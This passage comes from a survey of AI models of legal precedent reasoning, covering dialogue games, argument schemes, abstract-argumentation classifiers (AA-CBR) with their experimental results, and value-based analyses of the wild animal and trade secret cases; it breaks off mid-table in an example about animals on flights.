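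The remedy is to write the court's reason into the rule. The precedent then supplies "if the defendant deceived the plaintiff, the plaintiff wins", and the plaintiff opens with it. When the defendant replies with obtainability and disclosure, the plaintiff cites the priority that the earlier court set, and the defendant has no reply. Whoever encodes the precedents decides whether to write the rules this way, and that decision should depend on whether the opinions state their reasons clearly enough to hold later courts to them.

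### Whether winning depends on what the parties think of

In the four-move game, the plaintiff was winning after her second argument. If the defendant's lawyer had not known about the reverse-engineering case, the plaintiff would have won. She could also have lost much sooner by opening with her security measures, since the defendant would have distinguished the deception case immediately. A natural objection is that what the law requires should not depend on which arguments the lawyers think of.

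Prakken's definition of winning partly answers this. Whether a player wins depends on whether the other player could reply with the premises introduced so far, even if he overlooks the reply. Forgetfulness can therefore affect only which premises are introduced, and a program can prevent this by trying every opening and introducing everything the case base allows. The result then depends on the precedents, the common-sense rules and who has the burden of proof.

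The common-sense rules are harder to deal with. Someone has to write them, and in the example a single rule about dishonest conduct changes the winner. In Horty's models someone also has to list the factors, but a factor only has to favor one side, while a common-sense rule about priority can decide the dispute by itself.

Some dependence on the parties is realistic, because lawyers do lose cases by missing arguments. But a binding precedent binds the court even if neither lawyer cites it. A judge should therefore first check every precedent for relevant differences, as the reason model requires, and turn to the game only if the case is still undecided.

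### From the game to argument schemes

Later researchers described the moves as argument schemes, which are standard patterns of argument together with the critical questions an opponent can ask about them. Wyner and Bench-Capon, in *Argument Schemes for Legal Case-based Reasoning*, extracted schemes from HYPO, CATO and IBP. Prakken, Wyner and colleagues (2013) then made these schemes precise in *A formalisation of argumentation schemes for legal case-based reasoning in ASPIC+*. ASPIC+ is a general framework for building arguments out of rules and determining which arguments attack which. It distinguishes attacks on a premise, on a conclusion, and on the step between them. An attack on the step is called an undercutter.

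The basic scheme is HYPO's opening step, in which an arguer cites a similar precedent and asks for the same outcome. An opponent who draws a distinction undercuts this argument by denying that the shared factors and the old outcome justify the conclusion in the new case, without disputing the factors or the outcome themselves.

Bench-Capon and Atkinson include CATO's answers to a distinction, in which another factor substitutes for a missing one or cancels an additional one.

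These answers help the plaintiff in the new trade secret case. Suppose she cites the deception case. The defendant distinguishes it because he deceived nobody, and she replies that he bribed her employee, which is also an improper means of getting a secret. He adds that her product can be reverse-engineered. She replies that the information in the deception case was obtainable elsewhere, which counted against that plaintiff in much the same way.

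The defendant can cite the bribery case and the reverse-engineering case, but the plaintiff has a better distinction for each. The plaintiff in the bribery case took no security measures, and nobody used improper means in the reverse-engineering case. Neither precedent has another factor that could make up for the difference.

I think this gives the plaintiff the better argument, although both outcomes remain permitted. Bench-Capon and Atkinson let the court decide whether a cancelling factor is strong enough, and the same must be true of substitutes. A judge who thinks deception is much worse than bribery can reject the plaintiff's first reply without contradicting any precedent.

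Bench-Capon and Atkinson also let the parties dispute whether a factor is present, which the earlier schemes took as given. They apply the schemes to one issue at a time. Suppose a plaintiff took security measures and told outsiders her secret, but made them promise to keep it. To show that she kept the information secret, she cites *Bryce v. Gladstone* (1982), where the plaintiff had taken security measures, had not told outsiders the secret, and won on that issue. The defendant distinguishes *Bryce* because of the disclosures, and she replies that the outsiders' promises cancel them. Even if the court agrees with her, the defendant can still argue that her security measures were inadequate.

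The schemes also had to handle factors that come in degrees, such as the length of a taxpayer's stay abroad. Prakken and Sartor had divided that length into two factors, long and short, and saw no theoretical obstacle to handling degrees properly. Bench-Capon disagreed. Suppose one taxpayer stayed abroad for 20 months, while another stayed for only 12 but has an additional factor in his favor. Nobody can tell which has the stronger case without a precedent that compares the two, so we can no longer assume that the case with more factors is stronger. In *Argumentation Schemes for Reasoning about Factors with Dimensions*, Atkinson, Bench-Capon and colleagues later extended the ASPIC+ schemes to factors that come in degrees.

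## Classifying new cases by abstract argumentation

In Prakken and Sartor's dialogue game, the players bring in arguments one move at a time. A program can instead lay out all the arguments at once, record which ones attack which, and work out which survive. In 2016, Kristijonas Čyras, Ken Satoh and Francesca Toni applied this idea to past cases and called their method abstract argumentation for case-based reasoning, or AA-CBR. It turns a case base into a classifier, a program that gives every new case one of two answers.

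### Which arguments survive

An argumentation framework, which Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995, consists of a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. It is abstract because it leaves out what the arguments claim, so only the pattern of attacks matters. There are several rules for deciding which arguments survive. AA-CBR uses a cautious one:

1. Accept every argument that nothing attacks.
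2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
3. Accept every argument that has no attackers left.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

The accepted arguments form the grounded extension. Every framework has exactly one, though it can be empty. For example, if the only two arguments attack each other, step 1 accepts neither and the extension is empty.

### From past cases to an answer

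Each past case is an argument for its own outcome. The user adds one more argument, the default, which has no features and gives the answer to fall back on when no past case applies. In a criminal court, that would be "not guilty". Paulino-Passos and Toni (2021), in *Monotonicity and Noise-Tolerance in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation (with Appendix)*, restate the rules for attacks. One past case attacks another if:

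- they have opposite outcomes,
- the attacker has every feature of the other case and at least one more, and
- no case with the attacker's outcome lies between them, with more features than the attacked case and fewer than the attacker.

The default counts as a past case, so other cases can attack it. The new case attacks every past case that has a feature the new case lacks, which removes it as irrelevant. The new case gets the default answer if the default survives, and the opposite answer otherwise.

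Suppose the question is whether a defendant is guilty, and the default is no. Feature *a* means that he killed someone, *b* that he acted in self-defense, and *c* that he used far more force than he needed. There are three past cases: {*a*} yes, {*a*, *b*} no, and {*a*, *b*, *c*} yes. The case {*a*, *b*, *c*} attacks {*a*, *b*}, which attacks {*a*}, which attacks the default. {*a*, *b*, *c*} does not attack the default because {*a*} has the same outcome and lies between them.

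If the new case is {*a*, *b*}, it removes {*a*, *b*, *c*}, because this defendant did not use excessive force. Nothing else attacks the past case {*a*, *b*}, so it survives and defeats {*a*}. The default then has no attackers left, and the answer is no. A new case {*a*, *d*}, where *d* means that the killing happened at night, removes both past cases that involve self-defense. {*a*} then survives and defeats the default, so the answer is yes.

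| New case | {*a*, *b*, *c*} yes | {*a*, *b*} no | {*a*} yes | Default no | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {*a*, *b*} | Irrelevant | Accepted | Rejected | Accepted | No |
| {*a*, *d*} | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Accepted | Rejected | Yes |
| {*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*} | Accepted | Rejected | Accepted | Rejected | Yes |
| {*b*, *d*} | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Accepted | No |

AA-CBR usually agrees with the most similar past cases. A relevant past case is called nearest if no other relevant case has all its features and more. Paulino-Passos and Toni (2020) proved in *Cautious Monotonicity in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation* that if all the nearest cases have the same outcome, AA-CBR gives that outcome, assuming no two past cases have the same features and opposite outcomes.

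### How AA-CBR differs from the constraint models

The result and reason models leave some cases undecided, whereas AA-CBR always gives an answer. In Prakken's undecided trade secret case, the information was not obtainable elsewhere, but in both precedents it was, so AA-CBR treats both as irrelevant and applies the default outcome. The default plays the same role here as the burden of proof in the dialogue game, and is an equally poor reason for the plaintiff to lose.

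AA-CBR also ignores which side a feature favors, which is useful when a feature has no fixed side. *Preference-Based Abstract Argumentation for Case-Based Reasoning (with Appendix)* (Gould, Paulino-Passos and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of blood pressure, which can be harmful when it is too high or too low.

Because AA-CBR ignores which side each factor favours, it can decide a case contrary to an *a fortiori* argument. Suppose a plaintiff was deceived, took security measures and disclosed her secret, and the information was not obtainable elsewhere. Her case is stronger than the deception case, which the plaintiff won even though the information was obtainable, so both constraint models require her to win. But AA-CBR discards the deception case as irrelevant because it has a feature that hers lacks, so she loses if the default is a win for the defendant.

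Paulino-Passos and Toni repair this by replacing each precedent with several cases, each with all the winner's factors and a different subset of the loser's factors. The deception case becomes four cases, one of which has only deception and security measures, and the plaintiff now wins. The number of cases doubles with each factor on the losing side, and Paulino-Passos and Toni say they did not aim for a scalable representation.

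Even after the repair, a feature that appears in no past case does not affect the outcome. If the plaintiff's product can also be reverse-engineered, she still wins, although neither precedent included that factor and under the constraint models the court could decide either way.

### When a predictable decision changes other answers

Adding a case to AA-CBR can reverse an answer it gave before, which is how case law should develop. If the only past case is a conviction for homicide, the answer for a defendant who killed in self-defense is "guilty". Once a court acquits such a defendant, the answer for the next one is "not guilty".

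More troublingly, AA-CBR's prediction for one case can reverse after a court decides another case exactly as AA-CBR predicted. Paulino-Passos and Toni proved that AA-CBR lacks cautious monotonicity, the property that if two conclusions follow from what is known, adding one of them to what is known does not remove the other.

In their example, courts have convicted one defendant of homicide, acquitted a second who killed in self-defense, convicted a third of defamation, and acquitted a fourth whose defamatory allegation was true. Ann and Bill each face both charges. Ann proves only self-defense, which doesn't answer the defamation charge, so AA-CBR predicts "guilty". Bill proves both self-defense and the truth of his allegation, so it predicts "not guilty".

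If the court tries Ann first and convicts her, as predicted, the prediction for Bill changes to "guilty". Ann's case has every feature of the earlier self-defense acquittal, plus others, and the opposite outcome, so it defeats that acquittal. The old homicide conviction then survives and defeats the default. The prediction for Bill therefore depends on whether he is tried before or after Ann.

The problem arises because the model stores facts and outcomes but no reasons. Ann lost because of the defamation, but the record does not show that self-defense still answered the homicide charge. The result model stores no reasons either, but it avoids this problem because when a precedent forces the outcome of a new case, the new decision settles only fact situations that the precedent had already settled.

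This can happen with real precedents too. Paulino-Passos and Toni built an AA-CBR model from the 32 public trade secret cases and considered two new disputes. In the first, the defendant's product was identical and he knew that the information was confidential, but the plaintiff had disclosed it in negotiations, taken no security measures and waived confidentiality. AA-CBR predicted a win for the plaintiff. The second dispute was the same except that the plaintiff had also told outsiders, and AA-CBR predicted a win for the defendant. But once the plaintiff's win in the first dispute was added to the case base, AA-CBR predicted that the plaintiff would win the second too, even though the defendant's position was stronger there. A lawyer representing the plaintiff in the first dispute and the defendant in the second could therefore win both by having the second decided first.

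Their solution is a cumulative version of AA-CBR. It goes through the past cases from the fewest features to the most, and adds a case to the framework only if the cases already there predict the wrong outcome for it. The program leaves out Ann's conviction because the model already predicts it, and the prediction for Bill remains "not guilty".

The cumulative version also handles contradictory cases. Suppose one defendant was convicted of homicide and another was acquitted on the same recorded facts. In the original version, the two cases attack each other, and neither they nor the default outcome of "not guilty" is accepted. The answer is therefore "guilty", with no accepted case to support it. The cumulative version keeps the conviction, because the default does not predict it, and drops the acquittal. The answer then has a supporting case, but it would still be "guilty" however many acquittals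 there were on those facts. If the default had been "guilty", the program would have kept an acquittal instead.

### Preferences, learned weights and images

Another limitation of the original AA-CBR is that it treats all features as equally important. Later versions by Gould and colleagues let users rank them. Suppose a past patient who exercised and ate well was in good health, a patient with an infection was in poor health, and the default outcome is poor health. A new patient exercises, eats well and has an infection. Plain AA-CBR predicts good health, because the infection case does not include exercise and diet and so cannot attack the good-health case. If a doctor ranks infection above exercise and diet, the infection case can attack the good-health case, and the prediction becomes poor health.

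They tested this version on people with brain tumors, using activity data from wrist sensors and patients' answers to questionnaires, and ranked the activity data higher. The task was to predict whether the next scan would show that the disease had progressed, or whether the patient would die. A second test also used how many times the disease had already progressed.

Gould and Toni (2025), in *Neuro-Argumentative Learning with Case-Based Reasoning*, have a program learn the importance of each feature. In their gradual version, every argument has a strength between 0 and 1, and cases can support as well as attack each other. Training adjusts the strengths of the arguments and links, much as in a neural network. The method can also handle more than two possible answers and features that come in degrees.

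de Olim Gaul, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation*, apply AA-CBR to artificial images of simple objects. A neural network identifies the objects and their properties, such as "large metal cube", and AA-CBR then classifies the image from these. The table compares the three versions with plain AA-CBR and with the best other method in each test.

| Version and data | Accuracy | Plain AA-CBR | Best other method |
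|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, tumor progression | 78% | 72% | 72% (decision tree) |
| Preferences, with past progression | 80% | 74% | 75% (decision tree) |
| Gradual, poisonous mushrooms | 98% | 48% | 99% (simple neural network) |
| Gradual, tumor grade | 86% | 67% | 85% (simple neural network) |
| Gradual, breast cancer | 95% | Not tested | 98% (simple neural network) |
| Gradual, iris species | 97% | Not tested | 97% (simple neural network) |
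| Images, three classes | 75% | 55% (without the additions) | 82% (neural network that identifies objects) |
| Images, six classes | 63% | Not tested | 91% (same network) |

Plain AA-CBR scored 48% on mushrooms because it gave every mushroom the same answer, as the other scores in that test show. The researchers had turned each property, such as cap color, into a set of yes-or-no features, one for each possible color. A mushroom has exactly one cap color, so no mushroom has all the features of another plus some more. Almost every past case is then irrelevant, and AA-CBR gives the default answer. The method needs cases that range from general to specific, and ordinary data tables often don't have that structure.

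Gould and Toni report the best results they observed. Training succeeded from 79% of the random starting points on the iris data, but from only 16% on breast cancer and 11% on tumor grade, so a user might need many attempts.

The image results are weaker, but one comparison favors the case-based method. In the training and validation images of one class, every large cube was gray, though color had nothing to do with the class. The test images did not have this pattern. With three classes, the accuracy of the best neural network fell from 99% on the validation images to 82% on the test images, while the case-based method stayed at about 75%. The case-based method seems to have relied less on the color pattern, although it was still less accurate.

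### Cases that never enter the debate

Some past cases, which Paulino-Passos and Toni call spikes, cannot affect any answer because an attack must come from the closest case. *Supported Abstract Argumentation for Case-Based Reasoning* (Gould, de Olim Gaul and Toni, 2025) gives an example about diet. The features are eating five fruits a day (A), eating too many calories (B), drinking enough water (C) and often eating fatty food (D). The default is an unhealthy diet, and the past cases are {A} healthy, {A, B} unhealthy, {A, B, C} healthy and {A, B, D} unhealthy.

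For a new patient with all four features, plain AA-CBR predicts a healthy diet. {A, B, C} defeats {A, B}, so {A} survives and defeats the default. {A, B, D} has no effect, because {A, B} lies between it and {A}. The supported version adds a support link from {A, B, D} to {A, B}, since they have the same outcome, and treats this as an attack by {A, B, D} on {A}. This changes the prediction to an unhealthy diet.

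Gould and colleagues proved that supports remove all spikes. They also argue that the new answer is better because more of the evidence favors it. However, the four past patients are evenly split, so the unhealthy side has a majority only if the default counts as evidence. Their paper has no accuracy results. In the image experiment, accuracy on the three-class test was 75.1% with supports and 74.3% without them, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

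### Past cases without factors

All these versions need every past case described by its features. Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases*, try to avoid this by requiring a list of factors only for the new case. A language model reads the text of each past case and judges whether the new case's factors cover everything relevant in it. If so, the model marks which of those factors are present in the past case, and an ordinary AA-CBR program then works out the answer. The texts of the past cases can stay private.

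The researchers tested this on invented credit card applications with ten possible factors. Each test had ten past cases and a new case with six to ten factors. An answer counted as correct if it matched what AA-CBR gives with the true factors. For comparison, they put all the cases into a single prompt, with or without instructions to argue the way AA-CBR does. These are the results for GPT-4o. In each pair, the first number is for a default of rejecting the application and the second is for a default of approving it.

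| Factors in the new case | Share of past cases that are relevant | Single prompt | Single prompt with instructions | One model call per past case, then AA-CBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | About 6% | 54%, 60% | 64%, 54% | 24%, 46% |
| 8 | 25% | 46%, 62% | 52%, 48% | 74%, 66% |
| 10 | 100% | 18%, 80% | 28%, 44% | 98%, 96% |

Fungwacharakorn and colleagues conclude that combining language models with symbolic reasoning matters more as the number of factors grows. But a new case with all ten factors covers every past case, so every past case is automatically relevant. With six factors, the models wrongly judged many past cases relevant. In roughly half of those tests, none of the ten past cases was relevant, so the correct answer was the default. A program that ignored the past cases and always gave the default would have done better than the new method.

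The hard step is noticing that a past case contains something missing from the new case's list. The experiment used older models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so newer ones may do better at this.

### What a reader can check

Researchers often recommend AA-CBR because people can follow its reasoning. This claim is fair for the original version when the list of features is short. For the defendant who killed in self-defense, the explanation has three steps: the default is acquittal, a past killer was convicted, and a past killer who acted in self-defense was acquitted. Anyone can check each step by comparing two lists of features, and a lawyer who disagrees can point to a feature missing from the lists.

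However, the explanation leaves out why a feature mattered. If Bill is convicted after Ann, the program can truthfully cite Ann's conviction, but the court convicted her for defaming someone without a defense, and Bill had one.

Large frameworks are also hard for people to interpret, as De Olim Gaul and colleagues acknowledge, and one of theirs has 900 cases. To save time, the program groups similar images and uses the center of each group as a case, so a reader who looks up a precedent will find an average instead of a real image.

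When a neural network supplies the features, a reader can check the debate but not the features it relies on. If the network misclassifies a cylinder as a cube, the answer can be wrong even if every later step is correct. In the image experiments, a person can at least spot the mistake by looking at the picture.

The gradual version is harder to check. It ranks cases by a learned score, a weighted sum of each case's features. On the breast cancer data it compares 364 past cases with one another, which makes about 66,000 possible links. Gould and Toni describe interpretability as the model's main advantage over a neural network, but the network in their comparison has no hidden layers. It has little more than one weight per feature for each answer, which is arguably easier to read than the debate. They leave a fuller analysis of interpretability to future work.

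When a language model identifies the factors in past cases, a person who receives an answer can see which factors it found in each case, but if the texts are private, she can't check whether it missed one.

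## Settling open cases by purposes: Pierson v. Post and the wild animal cases

When the precedents leave a case open, the dialogue game uses the burden of proof and AA-CBR uses a default outcome, and neither gives the loser much of a reason. A judge is more likely to ask which outcome better serves the purposes of the law. Researchers have developed models of this question mostly by studying three old disputes over wild animals that one person was pursuing and another took or drove away.

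### The ducks, the fox and the fish

In *Keeble v. Hickeringill* (England, 1707), the plaintiff owned a pond and made his living by luring wild ducks to it with decoys and selling them. The defendant maliciously fired guns to scare the ducks away. The plaintiff won.

In *Pierson v. Post* (New York, 1805), Post was hunting a fox on open land with horse and hounds when Pierson killed it and carried it off. Post sued and lost on appeal, because he had never had possession of the fox. (Pierson's name comes first because he brought the appeal.)

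In *Young v. Hitchens* (England, 1844), both men were commercial fishermen. Young had spread a net about half a mile long and was closing it around a shoal of fish. When the gap in the net was a few dozen feet wide, Hitchens went in, spread his own net and caught the fish. The court ruled for Hitchens.

American law teachers commonly use these cases, which make a compact test for a model because a few factors describe them, the judges discussed the purposes behind their decisions, and the first two cases don't settle the third. The table lists the factors one influential model uses and the purpose behind each.

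| Factor | Favors | Purpose it serves | Present in |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plaintiff was earning his living | Plaintiff | Productive work | *Keeble*, *Young* |
| The plaintiff was on his own land | Plaintiff | Enjoyment of property | *Keeble* |
| The plaintiff had not caught the animal | Defendant | Clear law and fewer lawsuits | All three |
| The defendant was earning his living | Defendant | Productive work | *Young* |

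Neither the result model nor the reason model settles *Young* on these factors. *Pierson* doesn't bind the court because Young, unlike Post, was earning his living. *Keeble* doesn't bind it either, even if the court there relied on the plaintiff's livelihood alone, because Hitchens was earning his living too and no earlier court had weighed a defendant's livelihood.

### Berman and Hafner's criticism

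Donald Berman and Carole Hafner introduced these cases to the field in a 1993 paper. They had the two sides in *Young* argue in HYPO's three steps. The defendant cites *Pierson*. The plaintiff distinguishes *Pierson* because he was earning his living, and cites *Keeble* to show that a plaintiff can win without having caught the animal. The defendant distinguishes *Keeble* because the plaintiff there owned the pond and the defendant there acted from malice, not in competition.

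The argument stops there because each side has pointed out real differences, and a list of factors does not show which of them matter more. Bench-Capon, in *The Missing Link Revisited*, found the same gap in Prakken and Sartor's rules. Once the rules encode *Pierson* and *Keeble*, adding either priority in *Young* creates no contradiction.

Berman and Hafner looked to the opinions for the purposes behind the decisions. The majority in *Pierson* wanted certainty, and feared that giving a right to anyone who had merely seen or chased an animal would be "a fertile source of quarrels". The court in *Keeble* wanted to encourage people who supply the nation's markets. In *Young* the same fish would reach the market whoever landed them, so the purpose behind *Keeble* favors neither side. The need for certainty then decides the case for Hitchens, as it decided *Pierson*.

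Purposes also help to sort the differences between cases. Young did not own the sea, which makes *Keeble* a weaker precedent for him. But this difference gives Hitchens little positive support, unless owning a pond gives someone a right to ducks that might land on it. Bench-Capon points out that the defendant in *Keeble* fired from his own land and never trespassed.

### Building a theory of the cases

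Bench-Capon had already sketched how values could guide the choice between precedents. Bench-Capon and Sartor, in *A Model of Legal Reasoning with Cases Incorporating Theories and Values* (2003), turned the idea into a procedure. Each side builds a theory made up of cases, factors, rules, and priorities among the rules and among the values. By "values" they mean the social purposes that the rules serve.

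The main inference is from a decision to a priority among values. If a rule for the plaintiff and a rule for the defendant both applied in a case and the plaintiff won, her rule outranks his. The values her rule serves then outrank the values his rule serves, and this ranking applies to any other rules that serve the same values. A side may also assert a priority that no precedent supports. Bench-Capon and Sartor call this priority arbitrary and count it against a theory that includes it.

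Before the court decides *Young*, the two lawyers could build these theories:

1. Hitchens's lawyer cites *Pierson* and uses one factor, that the plaintiff had not caught the animal. The rule "if the plaintiff had not caught the animal, the defendant wins" explains *Pierson* and gives him *Young*.
2. Young's lawyer adds *Keeble* and the plaintiff's livelihood. Both rules applied in *Keeble* and the plaintiff won, so earning a living outranks failing to catch the animal, and productive work outranks avoiding lawsuits. Young was earning his living, so he wins.
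3. Hitchens's lawyer replies that the plaintiff in *Keeble* was also on his own land. *Keeble* now establishes only that livelihood and land together outrank failing to catch the animal. This blocks Young's argument, but to win, Hitchens would have to assert that avoiding lawsuits outranks productive work, which is arbitrary.
4. Alternatively, Hitchens's lawyer accepts Young's reading of *Keeble* and adds that Hitchens was earning his living too. The factors for Hitchens now serve both productive work and the avoidance of lawsuits, while the factor for Young serves only productive work. If it is better to serve two good purposes than just one of them, Hitchens wins.

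Bench-Capon and Sartor think the fourth theory is the one that Berman and Hafner attributed to the judges. Its last step doesn't come from a precedent either, but they find it much easier to accept than an ordinary arbitrary priority. They don't turn that step into a general rule, because two purposes can interfere with each other.

The fourth theory's answer to *Young* does not depend on the priority that Young's lawyer drew from *Keeble*. Hitchens would win whether productive work outranked avoiding lawsuits or the other way around, because the two livelihoods cancel out. Linking factors to values decides the case by showing that both livelihoods serve the same purpose.

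The priority does matter in another case that Bench-Capon and Sartor consider, in which someone maliciously scares ducks away from a professional hunter on common land. The hunter wins under the fourth theory, because his livelihood outranks his failure to catch the ducks. If the theory also includes land ownership, as the third does, it gives no answer without another arbitrary priority. Berman and Hafner argue that ownership of the land played no significant part in the three cases, which supports deciding for the hunter.

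### Choosing between rival theories

The plaintiff wins *Young* under the second theory, and the defendant wins under the fourth. Bench-Capon and Sartor suggest preferring theories that explain more precedents, contain no contradictions, use fewer factors and rely less on arbitrary priorities.

Before the decision, these criteria favor Young, if they favor either side. Both theories explain *Pierson* and *Keeble* without contradiction, but Young's uses two factors instead of three, and every priority in it comes from a precedent. However, it leaves out Hitchens's livelihood. Bench-Capon and Sartor treat such an omission as making a theory less safe, because an opponent can bring in the missing factor. In their view, whether safety should prevail over simplicity depends on what the earlier opinions relied on, and no earlier opinion concerned a defendant who was earning his living. Once the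 court has decided for Hitchens, the fourth theory is clearly better because it explains one more case. The criteria are therefore more useful for explaining decisions than for predicting them.

Young's lawyer can also answer the fourth theory directly. The factor "not caught" covers both a hunter who has only seen an animal and one who has mortally wounded it. Bench-Capon and Sartor replace it with a dimension of control that runs through no contact, seen, started, wounded, mortally wounded and captured. The more control the plaintiff had, the better a decision for him protects property and the less it encourages lawsuits. A lawyer can turn any point on this range into a factor for either side.

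Young had the fish almost enclosed, so his lawyer could propose "the animal was nearly trapped" as a factor that serves property. Young's factors would then serve productive work and property, and Hitchens's would serve productive work and avoiding lawsuits, so the outcome would depend on whether property outranks avoiding lawsuits. Bench-Capon's tentative ranking puts property first, productive work second and avoiding lawsuits last, so Young would win with the new factor and lose without it. A win for Young would contradict neither precedent, because Post had only chased his fox.

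### From wild animals to trade secrets

*An empirical investigation of reasoning with legal cases through theory construction* (Chorley and Bench-Capon 2005) tested the approach on trade secret law with CATE, a program that helps a user build theories and then runs them. Chorley and Bench-Capon assigned each of CATO's 26 factors to one of five values: making confidentiality agreements, taking reasonable care of one's secrets, competing by legitimate means, avoiding questionable means, and protecting information of real worth. They acknowledge that they are not legal experts, but their values correspond closely to IBP's five issues.

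These values can settle Prakken's undecided case. Bribery and deception are both questionable means. Security measures and disclosure to outsiders both concern reasonable care, but they favor opposite sides. Reverse-engineerability and obtainability elsewhere both concern legitimate means. The table shows which values each side's factors serve.

| | Plaintiff's factors serve | Defendant's factors serve | Winner |
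|---|---|---|---|
| Deception case | Avoiding questionable means, reasonable care | Legitimate means, reasonable care | Plaintiff |
| Bribery case | Avoiding questionable means | Legitimate means, reasonable care | Defendant |
| New case | Avoiding questionable means, reasonable care | Legitimate means, reasonable care | ? |

The new case matches the deception case exactly, so the plaintiff should win, although the constraint models leave the outcome open.

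But this inference depends on how we read the deception case. If the court relied on deception alone, as in the reason model analysis, then avoiding questionable means outranks legitimate means and reasonable care together. The bribery case implies the opposite ranking, so the two precedents conflict over values even though they were consistent over factors. The conflict disappears if we assume that the court in the deception case also relied on the security measures. It also disappears if we assume that deception is worse than bribery, but then the deception case is a poor guide to a case about bribery.

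Grouping factors by value can also erase important distinctions. "Could be reverse-engineered" (F16) and "was reverse-engineered" (F25) both concern legitimate means. In the simplest version of the approach, a court that ranks something above F16 thereby ranks it above F25, even if it never considered F25.

### Chorley and Bench-Capon's results

They built theories from 14 cases, half of them won by plaintiffs, and tested them on 18 others. They used three methods:

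- The safe method took four cases and gave each side's rule all the factors in its favor, so the rules went no further than the decisions did.
- The simple method looked for the fewest factors that covered the 14 cases, and needed only two of them to set priorities.
- The value-driven method ranked the five values first and then picked four cases that supported the ranking.

In the first experiments, the highest-priority rule that applied to a case decided it. In the second set, every factor counted, with a weight that depended on its value. In the value-driven theory, for example, a confidentiality agreement had a weight of 1.5, legitimate means 0.7, reasonable care 0.3 and the other two values 0.1 each. Chorley and Bench-Capon tested each theory both with only the factors used to build it and with all 26, ranking the added factors only by their values. The table shows the range of wrong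 or missing answers across four ways of applying each theory.

| Theory | Rules, 18 test cases, original factors | Rules, 18 test cases, all factors | Weights, all 32 cases, original factors | Weights, all 32 cases, all factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 3–8 | 4–6 | 3–5 | 1–3 |
| Simple | 4–5 | 6–7 | 1 | 2–5 |
| Value-driven | 5–6 | 3–4 | 1–3 | 2–3 |

The results with rules are poor. Plaintiffs won 14 of the 18 test cases, so a program that always chose the plaintiff would have made only four mistakes. Only the value-driven theory with all 26 factors always made four or fewer.

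The results with weights are much better than always choosing the plaintiff, which would get 11 of the 32 cases wrong. However, these figures include the 14 cases that Chorley and Bench-Capon used to build and adjust the theories.

Chorley and Bench-Capon conclude that values help to determine how much a factor matters, because adding factors often improved the results. The value-driven theory supports this, since it did better on the test cases with all the factors however they applied it. The safe theory gives weaker support, because adding factors improved its results on the test cases when they used weights but usually worsened them when they used rules. They caution that one area of law and so few cases cannot give definitive answers.

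Some errors were unrelated to values. Most versions got *Mineral Deposits* wrong, apparently because no factor recorded that the plaintiff had lent the product in confidence.

Chorley later automated theory construction in the AGATHA program. In his 2016 dissertation at the University of Pittsburgh, Matthias Grabmair built VJAP (value judgment-based argumentative prediction), a program that learns the weights. It represents how each factor affects several interests, such as the plaintiff's interest in confidentiality and the public's interest in using freely available information. It constructs arguments for and against the plaintiff on each issue, some of them from precedents that made similar trade-offs, and adjusts the weights to fit the training cases. It then predicts the outcome of a new case and prints the arguments behind its prediction. VJAP correctly predicted roughly four in five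 of some 120 trade secret cases. That is lower than IBP's score, but the two programs were tested on different collections.

### Whether three cases can test a model

Many models explain the wild animal cases, and Bench-Capon and Sartor refer to six earlier analyses of them. Bench-Capon reaches the decision in *Young* by cancelling the values that both sides serve. *An exercise in formalising teleological case-based reasoning* (Prakken, 2002) uses a dialogue game in which players can argue that a decision would advance certain values or that a distinction is irrelevant to those values.

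This success is weak evidence for any of the models, because the theories above could have explained *Young* whichever way it came out, and the modelers already knew the outcomes when they chose the factors and values. Small choices in describing a case can also matter a lot. In one passage, Bench-Capon's summary of Berman and Hafner's factors leaves Young's livelihood out of his case, probably by oversight. Read literally, that list makes *Young* a stronger case for the defendant than *Pierson*, so the result model settles it without appeal to purposes.

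A dissenting judge in *Pierson* thought that killing foxes was useful enough for the law to protect the hunter. Bench-Capon suggests that the analysis may need a factor for this. Certainty would then outweigh a social benefit in *Pierson*, whereas the reverse is true in *Keeble*. He reconciles the two cases by noting that a man earning his living from ducks is clear proof that people value the activity.

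A fairer test is to keep the factors and values fixed and apply them to later disputes. In his history of HYPO, Bench-Capon mentions that researchers have treated a whale and a baseball as relevantly similar to the fox, the ducks and the fish.

In the whale case, *Ghen v. Rich* (Massachusetts, 1881), a whaler killed a whale with a lance, and it sank and later washed ashore. The finder sold it to Rich, who extracted the oil. Rich wins under the fourth theory if he was earning his living, because the whaler was also earning his living but never had possession. But the court decided for the whaler, relying on the custom of the trade. Modelers can repair the theory by treating a mortal wound as capture, which the opinion in *Pierson* supports.

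The baseball case is harder to repair. In 2001 Barry Bonds hit a record-setting home run into the stands in San Francisco. Alex Popov got his glove on the ball, but a crowd knocked him down before he had secured it, and Patrick Hayashi, who had done nothing wrong, picked it up. Neither man was earning his living or standing on his own land. *Popov v. Hayashi* (2002) matches *Pierson* on all four factors, so Hayashi should keep the ball. The judge instead ordered the men to sell it and split the money equally, because the crowd had unlawfully stopped Popov from completing the catch.

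A factor for the crowd's interference would let a court depart from *Pierson*, but no choice of factors or values can produce an equal split in a model where one side must win outright. A model could come closer if it treated the validity of each man's claim as a separate issue, counted both claims as valid, and included a rule for dividing property between people with equal claims.

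## Updating the model when the law changes

When a court settles an open case, its decision becomes a precedent, so the case base has to change along with the law. A new decision can fill a gap, distinguish an earlier precedent or overrule one. It can also change the law just by following precedent.

### What each kind of decision does to the priorities

Mullins uses an example about animals on flights. An airline refused to let a passenger bring his pet crocodile on board. He sued for discrimination and lost because the animal was a safety or hygiene risk, even though he kept it on a leash or in a cage. The crocodile case therefore ranks "risk" above "restrained". Later disputes may involve two more factors: the animal is an assistance animal, which favors the passenger, or the passenger gave the airline no notice, which favors the airline.

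The table shows four possible next decisions, each made when the crocodile case is the only precedent.

| What the court does | New case | Decision and reason | Main priorities afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fills a gap | Restrained, no notice | Airline wins because of no notice | Risk over restrained; no notice over restrained |
| Follows | Restrained, assistance animal, risk | Airline wins because of the risk | Risk over restrained and assistance together |
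| Distinguishes | Restrained, assistance animal, risk | Passenger wins because it is an assistance animal | Risk over restrained; assistance over risk |
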